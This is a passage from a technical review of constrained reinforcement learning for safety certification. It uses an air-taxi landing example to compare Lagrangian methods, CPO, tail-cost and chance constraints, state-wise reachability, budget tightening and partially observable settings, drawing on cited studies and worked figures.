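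The average over these rounds is the optimal mix, with a cost of 25. But engineers freeze one network, and depending on when they stop, they get A at a cost of 40 or B at a cost of 20. The mathematical guarantee applies to the average over training, while the manufacturer has to certify a single policy, such as the last one. Chow and colleagues make the related criticism that the Lagrangian method gives a safe policy only in the limit of long training and guarantees little about the policies along the way.

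### Instability near the limit

Real networks change gradually, which makes the swings worse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained why by treating training as a control loop, in which the multiplier is the command and the cost is the measurement. The multiplier adds up all past violations, which control engineers call integral control, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The multiplier is then too high, and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier falls while the cost is below the limit and is lowest when the cost rises past the limit again. Late correction causes oscillation in an aircraft's control loop in the same way, but here the oscillation happens over many rounds of training.

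Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier. One responds to the current violation and the other to how quickly the cost is changing, so the multiplier can rise before the cost reaches the limit. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gradually lowers the target from the initial cost to the limit, and it estimates and cancels disturbances such as noise and policy drift. On a task with a simulated racing car, the cost was over the limit for 81 per cent of training with the standard Lagrangian method, 72 per cent with Stooke's version and 47 per cent with the ADRC method.

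These violations matter for certification even in a simulator, because engineers may freeze the policy while its cost is still oscillating. Zhang and colleagues also examined finished policies on a swimming task. Policies trained with Stooke's version had an average cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28 per cent. The new method halved that rate. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, the standard Lagrangian method exceeded the cost limit of 25 on four of the nine tasks, with final costs between 25.5 and 30.5.

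Belouadah and colleagues attribute part of the problem to corrections that ignore how sensitive the cost is to changes in the network. The same correction may barely reduce the cost when sensitivity is low and overshoot badly when it is high. Their method adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget, and makes it smaller when the cost is more sensitive. All nine of the method's final costs were below 25.

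Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation and takes effect immediately. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this method steadied the multiplier and brought policies within the limit sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to stabilise a network that sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state.

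Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that most penalties begin only after a violation. Their method also rewards the policy for staying just under the limit, and this incentive fades as the cost falls further below it, so that the policy does not become overly cautious. With an incentive weight of 0.4, twice the penalty per unit of cost in the three-policy example, and the incentive's scale set to one unit of cost, the expected cost would settle at about 24.3. The resulting margin is far too small to cover an error in the simulator.

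None of these methods solves the problem of rare events. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their correction depends on accurate cost estimates, which become noisy when costs are sparse. Suppose the air taxi is allowed to come inside 10 m on one approach in 300,000, the allowance for a major failure condition. A training batch the size Shankar and colleagues used for their quadcopter holds about 197 approaches, so a policy that just met the allowance would cross the 10 m limit in about one batch in 1,500. The measured cost would be zero in every other batch, so the program would have almost no data for setting the penalty weight.

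### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues developed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the budget. At each update, CPO looks for the new policy with the largest predicted gain in reward whose predicted cost is at most d. It also requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, to be at most a small amount δ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next.

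The prediction can be wrong, because it uses those same states, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

As before, γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

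With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows the discounted cost to exceed the budget by up to 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the theorem, though correct, rules nothing out with these values. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With the same δ and ε, that allows an excess of about 563, while the maximum possible cost is 200.

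The bound is so loose because it assumes that small changes in behaviour add up in the worst possible way over the whole future. To reduce the permitted excess from 140 to 1, engineers would have to make δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow. The bound is undefined for the air taxi's undiscounted cost, because γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy strictly within the budget, but rejected it because its steps would be too small.

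The practical algorithm uses approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations around the current policy and calculates the multiplier from scratch. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If no step would satisfy them, it makes an update aimed only at lowering the cost. As a further precaution, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

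CPO held the cost near the limit in all its original experiments and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. The Lagrangian method did worse. In the circle task with a four-legged robot, it kept the cost roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at about the 350th round, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. In later tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO finished above the limit of 25 on at least four of nine tasks, with costs between 26.9 and 33.3.

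CPO's bound is therefore of little use for certifying the air taxi. It applies to an update during training, concerns an average under the simulator's dynamics, and is weaker than the trivial limit at realistic settings. The certificate requires separate evidence about the frozen policy, whichever method produced it.

### The case for separate objectives

Separate objectives still have practical advantages for certification. The first is that engineers can trace the safety requirement. They write the rule that the aircraft must stay 10 m from the building as one line in the cost function, then measure the resulting cost and compare it with a budget. They can therefore trace the quantity that training was supposed to limit back to the requirement, although they can't do this for individual network weights.

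A budget's units also do not depend on the reward. If the engineers multiply all rewards by ten, the range of penalties that selects policy B moves from 0.2–0.3 to 2–3, so an unchanged penalty of 0.25 now selects A. The budget of 25 still leads to the same mix. Engineers can therefore revise the reward for comfort or battery use without deriving the safety limit again.

A safety team can review the cost function independently. The cost function is usually much shorter than the reward function, and the team can judge whether it describes the hazard without knowing how training works. The team can also run the frozen policy in its own simulator and measure the cost directly.

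Training merges the reward and safety objectives again, which is the main objection to separating them. At every update, the Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into one number, r − λc. The finished network has one set of weights, and nobody can identify the part that keeps the air taxi away from the building. However, the requirement, the measurement and the decision to accept or reject the policy remain separate.

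Some methods avoid combining reward and safety into one score. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, describe one called CRPO, which alternates between updates that raise the reward and updates that lower the cost. Their own method starts with a simple controller that engineers have already shown to be safe. A network adds corrections, initially zero, to the controller's commands, and the method adjusts any update that would break a safety limit on a chosen set of test scenarios. This keeps safety out of the score, but the method checks only the chosen scenarios, and Cao and colleagues tried it on two simple problems. Both methods still produce a single controller that handles both safety and performance, so separating the two in flight requires a second component, such as a safety filter.

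### Gaps in the cost function

A policy can meet its budget and still be dangerous if the cost function is incomplete. The air taxi's cost counts decisions made within 10 m of the building. Suppose the simulator ends an episode when the aircraft hits the building. An aircraft flying straight at the wall at 10 m/s covers the last 10 m in one second, so the crash incurs a cost of 10. Passing the building at 9.9 m for four seconds incurs a cost of 40. If a policy crashed on one approach in 20 and stayed outside 10 m on the rest, its expected cost would be 0.5, within even the strict budget of 1.

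The reward would discourage such a policy, because a crashed aircraft doesn't complete its landing. But then safety would depend on the reward, which defeats the purpose of a separate safety constraint. The engineers could fix this gap by giving a crash a safety penalty for every decision left in the episode. They would still have to think of other hazards that the present definition doesn't penalize, such as a crane on the far side of the approach path or a descent too steep to stop.

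Strong optimisation makes such gaps more dangerous. Training favours behaviour that earns reward without incurring cost, so if an unlisted hazard lies on a quicker path, the policy will tend to take that path. A tighter cost budget does not help, since the behaviour has no measured cost. A better training algorithm may even make the problem worse by finding the gap sooner.

Adding every conceivable hazard to the cost has drawbacks too. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) argue that the choice of reward and cost critically affects safety. They write that too liberal a choice increases risk, while too protective a choice can remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, and that excessive constraints can reduce overall safety. For example, an air taxi that breaks off its landing at every slight gust may keep well away from the building but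 run its battery low. The safety team should therefore review simulated approaches that were assigned little or no cost and ask experienced pilots whether any were unsafe.

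## From a limit on average cost to a limit on every flight

Even a complete cost function leaves open how the cost falls on individual flights, because the budget limits only the average. With the common benchmark budget of 25 over 1,000 decisions, the air taxi may spend an average of 2.5 seconds per approach inside 10 m, or 7.5 seconds per flight hour. It can use up this allowance in very different ways:

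| How the air taxi reaches an average cost of 25 | Approaches that come inside 10 m | Average cost of the worst 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 decisions inside 10 m on every approach | 100 per cent | 25 |
| 250 decisions on one approach in 10 | 10 per cent | 250 |
| All 1,000 decisions on one approach in 40 | 2.5 per cent | 250 |

All three policies meet the budget exactly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the Lagrange multiplier responds only to average cost, so policies with the same average get the same correction. The method therefore does not steer training away from the policy that flies one approach in 40 entirely inside the forbidden zone.

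### A budget equal to a probability

Engineers can also use a CMDP to limit how often a crossing happens, by assigning a cost only on entry into a failure state, as Kushwaha and colleagues do. The simulator assigns a cost of 1 at the first decision inside 10 m and then ends the approach, so the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a crossing. Setting d = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ then limits that probability to the catastrophic allowance per approach.

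If the reward includes a penalty for every second of flight, ending the approach at a crossing also ends the penalties, which creates an incentive to cross. Engineers can avoid this by adding a flag to the state that records whether a crossing has happened. The simulator applies the cost when the flag changes and lets the approach continue. A second cost with its own budget can then cover collisions.

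The simpler cost of 1 for every decision inside 10 m also works, because the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations, as Wachi and colleagues show. But this cost is stricter than necessary. If a typical crossing lasts 40 decisions, limiting the expected number of violations to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ limits the probability of a crossing to a fortieth of that.

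A budget this small makes learning difficult. Crossings were already too rare to guide training at the allowance for a major failure condition, and here they are 10,000 times rarer. An error of 0.001 in the predicted future cost would be three million times the budget. Underestimating future cost is dangerous even with ordinary budgets. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies it as a key cause of violations during training, and counters it by raising the estimates in high-cost regions.

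In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that learning tended to stall when the constraint signal recorded only whether an episode contained a violation, possibly because the signal was sparse. They used a cost at every step instead.

Discounting adds another problem because it gives later violations less weight. With γ at 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066, so a policy that violated the constraint halfway through every approach would have an expected cost of only 0.0066. A violation at the last step counts as about 0.00004, so a discounted budget of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ would permit a last-step violation on one approach in 130,000.

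Mestres and colleagues derive a remedy that in effect multiplies the permitted probability by the weight of the last step. For the air taxi, this lowers the discounted budget by a factor of 23,000, to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The correction is safe but makes the constraint much stricter for early violations. Training without discounting avoids the correction, though Mestres and colleagues got better practical results with discounting.

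Discounting does no harm if we only need to know whether a probability is zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the probability of reaching a safe destination without a violation on the way. Discounting gives early arrivals more weight, but it doesn't change which states give the policy some chance of success.

### Chance constraints and tail cost

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that any decision in an episode violates a safety limit. For the air taxi, this is P(any decision inside 10 m) ≤ p, the same condition as the budget on first crossings. According to Wachi and colleagues, a joint chance constraint is hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate it or assume simple known dynamics. Other methods limit the expected cost at each decision separately. For the air taxi, that cost is the probability of being inside 10 m. Since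 the probabilities of 1,000 decisions can add up, each one would have to stay below 3.3 × 10⁻¹³.

A chance constraint gives the certifying authority a probability per flight, but that probability is averaged over the simulated weather. If one approach in a million meets a violent crosswind, the policy could cross the line on one in 3,000 of those approaches and still satisfy the constraint. The constraint also does not measure severity, so passing at 9.9 m for a tenth of a second counts as much as hitting the wall.

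Tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), does take severity into account, because it is the average cost of the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR₀.₁, the average over the worst 10 per cent of episodes, is 100.

Training needs a formula that doesn't require sorting all possible episodes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, quote the usual one, which in the notation used here is:

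CVaR_α = the smallest value, over all ν, of ν + E[ max(0, C − ν) ] / α

Here C is the cost of an episode and α is the fraction of episodes in the tail. At the best ν, at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν. The training program can adjust ν together with the policy, and only episodes with a cost above ν add to the penalty.

If the air taxi's CVaR₀.₁ is at most 25, at least 90 per cent of its approaches cost no more than 25 each, but one approach in 100 could still cost 250 if the other nine in the worst tenth cost nothing. If an approach costs 1 when it includes any crossing and 0 otherwise, CVaR₀.₁ is ten times the probability of a crossing (up to a maximum of 1), so it adds nothing to a chance constraint. Tail cost is therefore most useful for hazards whose harm builds up, such as time spent above a speed limit.

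### A remaining budget carried in the state

Under an ordinary CMDP constraint, an aircraft that has already spent two seconds too close to the building acts no differently from one that has spent none, because the policy doesn't see the cost so far. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, it starts at d and falls with every cost:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

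The policy receives z as an input and can act more cautiously as z shrinks. If z falls below zero, the environment replaces the normal reward with a penalty. Sootla and colleagues require the total cost to stay within the budget almost surely, that is, with probability one. They give aircraft landing as an example where a probability of 0.99 may not be enough. For the air taxi, a budget of 25 would allow up to 2.5 seconds inside 10 m on any approach, and a budget of 0 would allow no crossing.

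In theory the penalty is infinite, but Sootla and colleagues use a finite one in practice. They prove that, as the penalty grows, the value of the best policy converges to its value under the infinite penalty. However, any finite penalty brings back the trade-off between reward and safety. Suppose passing closer to the building earns one extra unit of reward and a violation carries a total penalty of n units. The policy then gains by passing closer whenever the added probability of a violation is less than 1/n. To keep that probability below 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the penalty would have to be about three billion times the gain. A network could hardly learn such large values and still notice small differences in reward.

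*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that a probability-one constraint treats all violations as equally bad, so the policy may get little guidance on how to improve after a violation. The constraint may also be impossible to satisfy. If the simulator draws gusts from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, every landing has some chance of a violation. Engineers would have to cap the gusts, and the guarantee would hold only for gusts up to that cap.

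This method can train one policy for a range of budgets. Sootla and colleagues did this by picking the starting budget at random during training, so engineers could lower the limit later without retraining. Wachi and colleagues note that *Sauté RL* guarantees safety only after training has converged. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces violations during training by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds. In flight, though, the air taxi must estimate its remaining budget from only a noisy distance reading.

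### Limits on every state

To avoid a violation, the policy must act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose the air taxi is 11 m from the building, is drifting towards it at 2 m/s and can decelerate at no more than 1 m/s². It needs 2 m to stop, so it will come within 9 m of the building. The aircraft is still outside the forbidden zone, but no policy can keep it there. Reachability methods identify the states from which some policy can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.

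Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a positive cost budget doesn't suit hard requirements such as avoiding collisions. They train a network to estimate φ(s), the probability that the policy will ever violate the limit after starting in state s. It follows a simple rule:

φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise φ(s) = the average of φ over the possible next states

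The feasible set is the set of states where φ is zero. The policy is trained to maximise reward while staying in this set and, if it is outside, to return with as little further cost as possible. When the outcome is uncertain, training weights the two objectives by the probability of a violation under the safest policy. In simulated tests, the method had few violations and sometimes none.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains that using one multiplier for all states usually makes the policy too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. With a separate multiplier for each state, training can penalise risk beside the building without discouraging speed in open air.

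Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe only if its expected cost is below the threshold and every state that can follow it has a safe action available. A low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another. Their algorithm has to learn the costs and dynamics, so it violates the constraints while it explores, but the average number of violations per episode falls as learning continues.

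*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes how to plan for the worst disturbance instead of an average one. In its model, an opponent chooses the disturbance after seeing the controller's action. The method combines reward and safety into one value, capped at the safety value. The paper proves that, in problems with finitely many states, the policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged. It also reports near-zero violations with neural networks on continuous control tasks.

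Of all these constraints, limits on every state come closest to requiring that no approach ever comes inside 10 m. But they hold only for disturbances that the model allows, and only if the learned function is accurate. A network that estimates φ as 0.000 could easily be wrong in the fourth decimal place, an error far larger than 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The function is useful for guiding training, but certification would need separate proof that it is accurate.

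### Tail costs of trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming measured how the standard algorithms behave in their worst episodes. They used simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used test collection, with a cost budget of 25 over at most 1,000 decisions. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. They tested Lagrangian versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO, along with CPO and a related constrained method, FOCOPS. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time and the random variation in its actions switched off. The tail cost is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes.

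| Task | Method | Tail cost ÷ budget | Tail cost | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 5.4 | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 5.6 | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 9.2 | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 9.8 | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
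| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.1 | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

No combination had a tail cost within the budget. Only CPO met the budget on average, and its policies barely did the task. Their worst tenth of episodes accounted for about 14 of the average cost of 19, while the other episodes averaged less than 6. The remaining eight combinations had average costs about two to three and a half times the limit. Most of the table is therefore evidence that training failed to meet the ordinary constraint, and only the CPO result shows an acceptable average with a tail cost over the budget. Switching off the random variation in the actions also changes the cost, which may explain part of the excess.

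Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating estimated whether a violation lay ahead, and pursued reward only in states from which the policy could still avoid one.
- Budget as state followed *Sauté RL*, with four combinations of budget and penalty.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusted its multiplier to the costs of the ten most recent training episodes instead of the average cost.
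- A quantile critic predicted 32 levels of future cost for each state and action, and penalised the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint became stricter, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two methods that Tetteh and Fleming tried had tail costs between 200 and 420 with almost no return. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also discourages the task. Each configuration had only one training run, so better tuning might have changed some results, but four quite different methods showed the same pattern.

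Results were very different on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body runs under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest quarter of its predicted costs and explores optimistically. On three of four tasks, the tail cost of every training run was within budget. On the fourth, four of five runs stayed within budget and the other had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a tail cost of 0, against 597 for SAC-Lagrangian. A variant that penalised only the average predicted cost did just as well on the two tasks where they tried it, so the success did not depend on a tail constraint.

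On four navigation tasks, by contrast, OQ-SAC never controlled the tail cost. On PointPush1, its mean cost was 20 and its tail cost, the average over the worst tenth of episodes, was 204. That average can be at most ten times the overall mean, so nearly all the cost came from those episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that training controlled the tail only where policies could reliably be safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5 per cent of those on another locomotion task, usually with a high return. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were both safe and successful. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The return stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, 94 per cent of episodes were safe, but the tail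 cost was 116 and the robot achieved nothing. These figures come from a single training run for each number of hazards, and Tetteh and Fleming can't separate the effect of navigation itself from the effect of how costs arise in it.

The air taxi has features of both groups. Its cost depends on where it flies, as in navigation, but there is only one building, in a known place, and a safe and successful path should exist on almost every approach. Tail control is therefore plausible, although even a single hazard gave a tail cost 1.6 times the budget in the navigation test. Even if the air taxi met a tail budget of 25, it would be far from certification, because it could still spend an average of 2.5 seconds inside 10 m on bad approaches.

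### Training to a tighter budget

Engineers can also keep the ordinary constraint but tighten its budget from d to d − ε during training. The true expected cost then stays within d as long as training errors add no more than ε. If ε is too small, it doesn't cover the errors, and if it is too large, the policy gives up reward unnecessarily.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, shrink the margin as the learner gathers data, since a large margin is needed only while estimates of the dynamics are poor. They also add terms that damp the oscillation of the Lagrangian method, because a policy that keeps oscillating around the tightened limit can also overshoot the margin.

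In older analyses, a policy 10 under budget could cancel out one 10 over. Zuo and colleagues add up only the excesses. They prove that the excess in each episode is at most the learning error minus the margin, or zero if the margin is larger. They choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the error, so almost all later excesses are zero and the total stays nearly constant however long training lasts. In earlier methods with a guarantee for the final policy, the bound on the total excess grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

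The proof also limits how much reward is lost by adding the margin. It does this by mixing the best policy within the budget with a policy whose cost is well below the budget. In the three-policy example, the best mix earned 7 at a cost of 25, and the hovering policy C has a reward and cost of 0. To cut the cost by 5, the air taxi could hover on a fifth of its approaches, which would reduce the reward by a fifth, to 5.6. The best policy under the tightened budget of 20 does at least as well. It is B, which earns 6. The possible loss is larger when even the safest policy has a cost close to the budget, because the mix then needs a larger share of that policy.

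The theorem guarantees that the final policy's expected cost is within the true budget. But the margin shrinks so slowly that making it ten times smaller takes about a million times as many episodes. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious. Violations still stayed near zero in randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. This suggests that tightening works with much smaller margins than the proof requires, but the proof does not cover those margins.

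Tetteh and Fleming tried fixed tightening on locomotion tasks, training to budgets of 10 and 5 and testing against 25. SAC-Lagrangian then had a tail cost of 0 on both tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did on one. On these tasks, lowering the average cost was enough to control the tail, though each result comes from a single training run.

For the air taxi, a budget of 5 would still allow half a second inside 10 m on every approach. Increasing the distance threshold is more useful than lowering the budget. If training assigns a cost inside 13.1 m, the distance that includes the sensor, delay and gust allowances, crossings happen more often and give the policy more to learn from. Engineers would have to estimate the rate of crossings at 10 m separately, because the rate at 13.1 m doesn't directly give it.

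### Two meanings of safe with high probability

Theoretical papers often guarantee safety with high probability, or even zero violation, but these guarantees may apply only to a policy's average cost. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, defines the violation in an episode as the policy's expected cost minus the budget. An algorithm with zero violation in this sense uses only policies whose expected cost is within the budget, but the cost of any single episode can still exceed it.

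*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives one of the stronger guarantees of this kind. The method learns a model of the dynamics, samples many plausible versions of it, and requires the policy's expected cost to stay within a tightened budget in all of them. With high probability, at least one version is close to the true dynamics, so the policy's true expected cost stays within the original budget. The guarantee covers every training episode.

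Suppose the probability is 99 per cent and the budget is 25. In 99 of 100 training programmes, every policy tried would have an expected cost of at most 25. The 99 per cent is the confidence in the learned model, not the share of flights that are safe. Each of those policies could still bring the air taxi within 10 m for 2.5 seconds on every approach, even if the confidence were raised to 99.9999 per cent.

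Engineers could apply the budget of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to first crossings instead, which would make the guarantee about flights. But the method assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that engineers know how far the true dynamics can differ from their initial model, and that they already have a policy that meets the catastrophic allowance with room to spare under all dynamics within that range. Most of the safety argument would therefore have to exist before learning began.

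The theorem would also require at least 750,000 model versions for 99 per cent confidence with six state variables and a moderate difference between model and reality (a bound of 2 in the theorem's units). That is before setting how close one of the versions has to be to reality. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, but those runs had no formal guarantee.

### Safe gradients on a humanoid and a drone

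Mestres and colleagues limit the cost during training without a Lagrange multiplier. At each update, their method takes the direction that would most improve the reward and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a condition on the cost:

α × (expected cost − d) + predicted change in cost + (β/2) × (size of update)² ≤ 0

The positive constants α and β set how cautious the updates are. While the policy has slack, an update may increase the cost by at most a fixed share of that slack. If the share is a tenth and the budget is 25, a policy with a cost of 20 can rise to at most 20.5 after one update and 20.95 after two, without ever reaching 25. A policy that starts above the budget must reduce its excess by at least a tenth with each update.

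This works exactly only if the program has the true cost and its slope. Mestres and colleagues prove that when the program uses estimates from simulated episodes, the excess stays below a bound with high probability. The bound shrinks with more episodes per update but never falls below the systematic error of the estimates. Tightening the constraint by this bound restores the true limit. If the constraint directly limited the probability of a crossing, it would take more than 10²⁰ simulated approaches per update to reduce the sampling error to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 99 per cent overall confidence across 1,000 updates.

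Their experiments used a cost that is highest after a violation and falls gradually as the robot moves away from the limit, so the policy gets a signal before it violates the limit. They first trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, in ten-second episodes with 50 decisions a second. For walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the area supported by its feet. For squatting, the base had to stay above 0.4 m, and for crawling, the base and head had to stay below 0.2 m.

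Mestres and colleagues measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is closer to what a certifier needs to know than average cost is. In walking, their method had far fewer violations than ordinary proximal policy optimisation and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, it was safer than CPO and performed better, and it was safer than the Lagrangian method with almost the same performance. A fixed penalty did about as well when its weight suited the task, but Mestres and colleagues had no way to know the right weight in advance.

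They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The ordinary algorithm, with penalties for coming too close, gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training. Both the humanoid and drone policies then ran on real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

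However, the theorem does not cover these policies, because Mestres and colleagues used fewer simulated episodes than it requires and larger updates than it permits, and they have no tight limit on the systematic error. The evidence for these policies therefore comes from the tests, and they report that the robots were safer in practice than the theoretical bounds would suggest.

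## Keeping a constraint when the state is only partly observed

The air taxi's budgets, chance constraints and tail limits all refer to its true distance from the building. In flight, the policy receives only noisy range readings, so it can misestimate the constraint cost of its actions.

### The constrained partially observable process

The usual model for this problem is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, take the states, actions, rewards, costs and budget of a CMDP and add a set of observations, with a probability O(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. The cost still depends on the true state. The policy has only its history, meaning every observation and action so far:

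hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In a CMDP the best policy can depend on the current state alone, but when the state is only partly observed, the latest observation is not enough. A reading of 12 m fits both an aircraft hovering at 12 m and one drifting towards the building at 2 m/s, and distinguishing them requires earlier readings. An early event, such as a sluggish response to a command in the first seconds of the approach, may still matter at the end. The best policy may therefore need the whole history, which grows with every decision.

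If the engineers know the transition and observation probabilities, the belief can replace the history without losing anything relevant to the state. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates it:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over s gives the probability of each state s′ after the action. Multiplying by O(o | s′) gives more weight to states in which the new observation o is likely, and rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1. But Zaccaria and colleagues note that finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, even with a known model. Learning one without a model can take exponentially many samples.

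### Noise, hidden conditions and wrong beliefs

A noisy reading is the easiest problem to handle. If successive errors are independent, the policy can average several readings to estimate the true distance closely. The belief then represents the uncertainty in that estimate accurately, so the policy can keep further away while the uncertainty is large.

A hidden condition is harder to handle because the sensors may work perfectly and still not reveal it. Suppose a worn actuator halves the air taxi's braking, from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², and the aircraft is 13 m from the building, drifting towards it at 2 m/s. With a healthy actuator, it needs 2 m to stop and can stop 11 m from the building. With the worn one, it needs 4 m and stops 9 m away. The range readings are the same in both cases until the aircraft brakes, so the policy can detect the wear beforehand only by comparing earlier commands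 with the aircraft's response.

The most dangerous case is a belief that is confidently wrong. If a glass wall reflects the sensor's beam and makes every reading 3 m too long, a belief built on the normal sensor model settles on the wrong distance, and each new reading makes it more certain. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found this kind of error in a four-legged robot that tracked its position from its own movements and consistently underestimated how far it had walked, by up to 18 per cent. More data of the same kind does not correct such an error, and neither does a policy that responds perfectly to its belief.

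### A limit that holds only on average over the belief

A constraint on average cost does not guarantee safety, even when the agent's belief about the state is correct. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that can cross a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A earns more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The cost budget is 5, and a sensor correctly reports whether tunnel A is rocky 80 per cent of the time.

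Taking tunnel A has a cost of 10 if there are rocks and 0 if there are none. A rover that always takes it has an expected cost of 5, exactly the budget. In half of all runs, the sensor reports rocks, which raises the believed probability of rocks to 80 per cent and the expected cost to 8. The optimal policy still enters the tunnel, because the expected cost of 2 in the other half of the runs keeps the average at 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

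Making the policy deterministic doesn't help, since the rover in this example doesn't randomise at all. Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit at every belief the policy can reach:

expected cost so far + expected future cost ≤ budget

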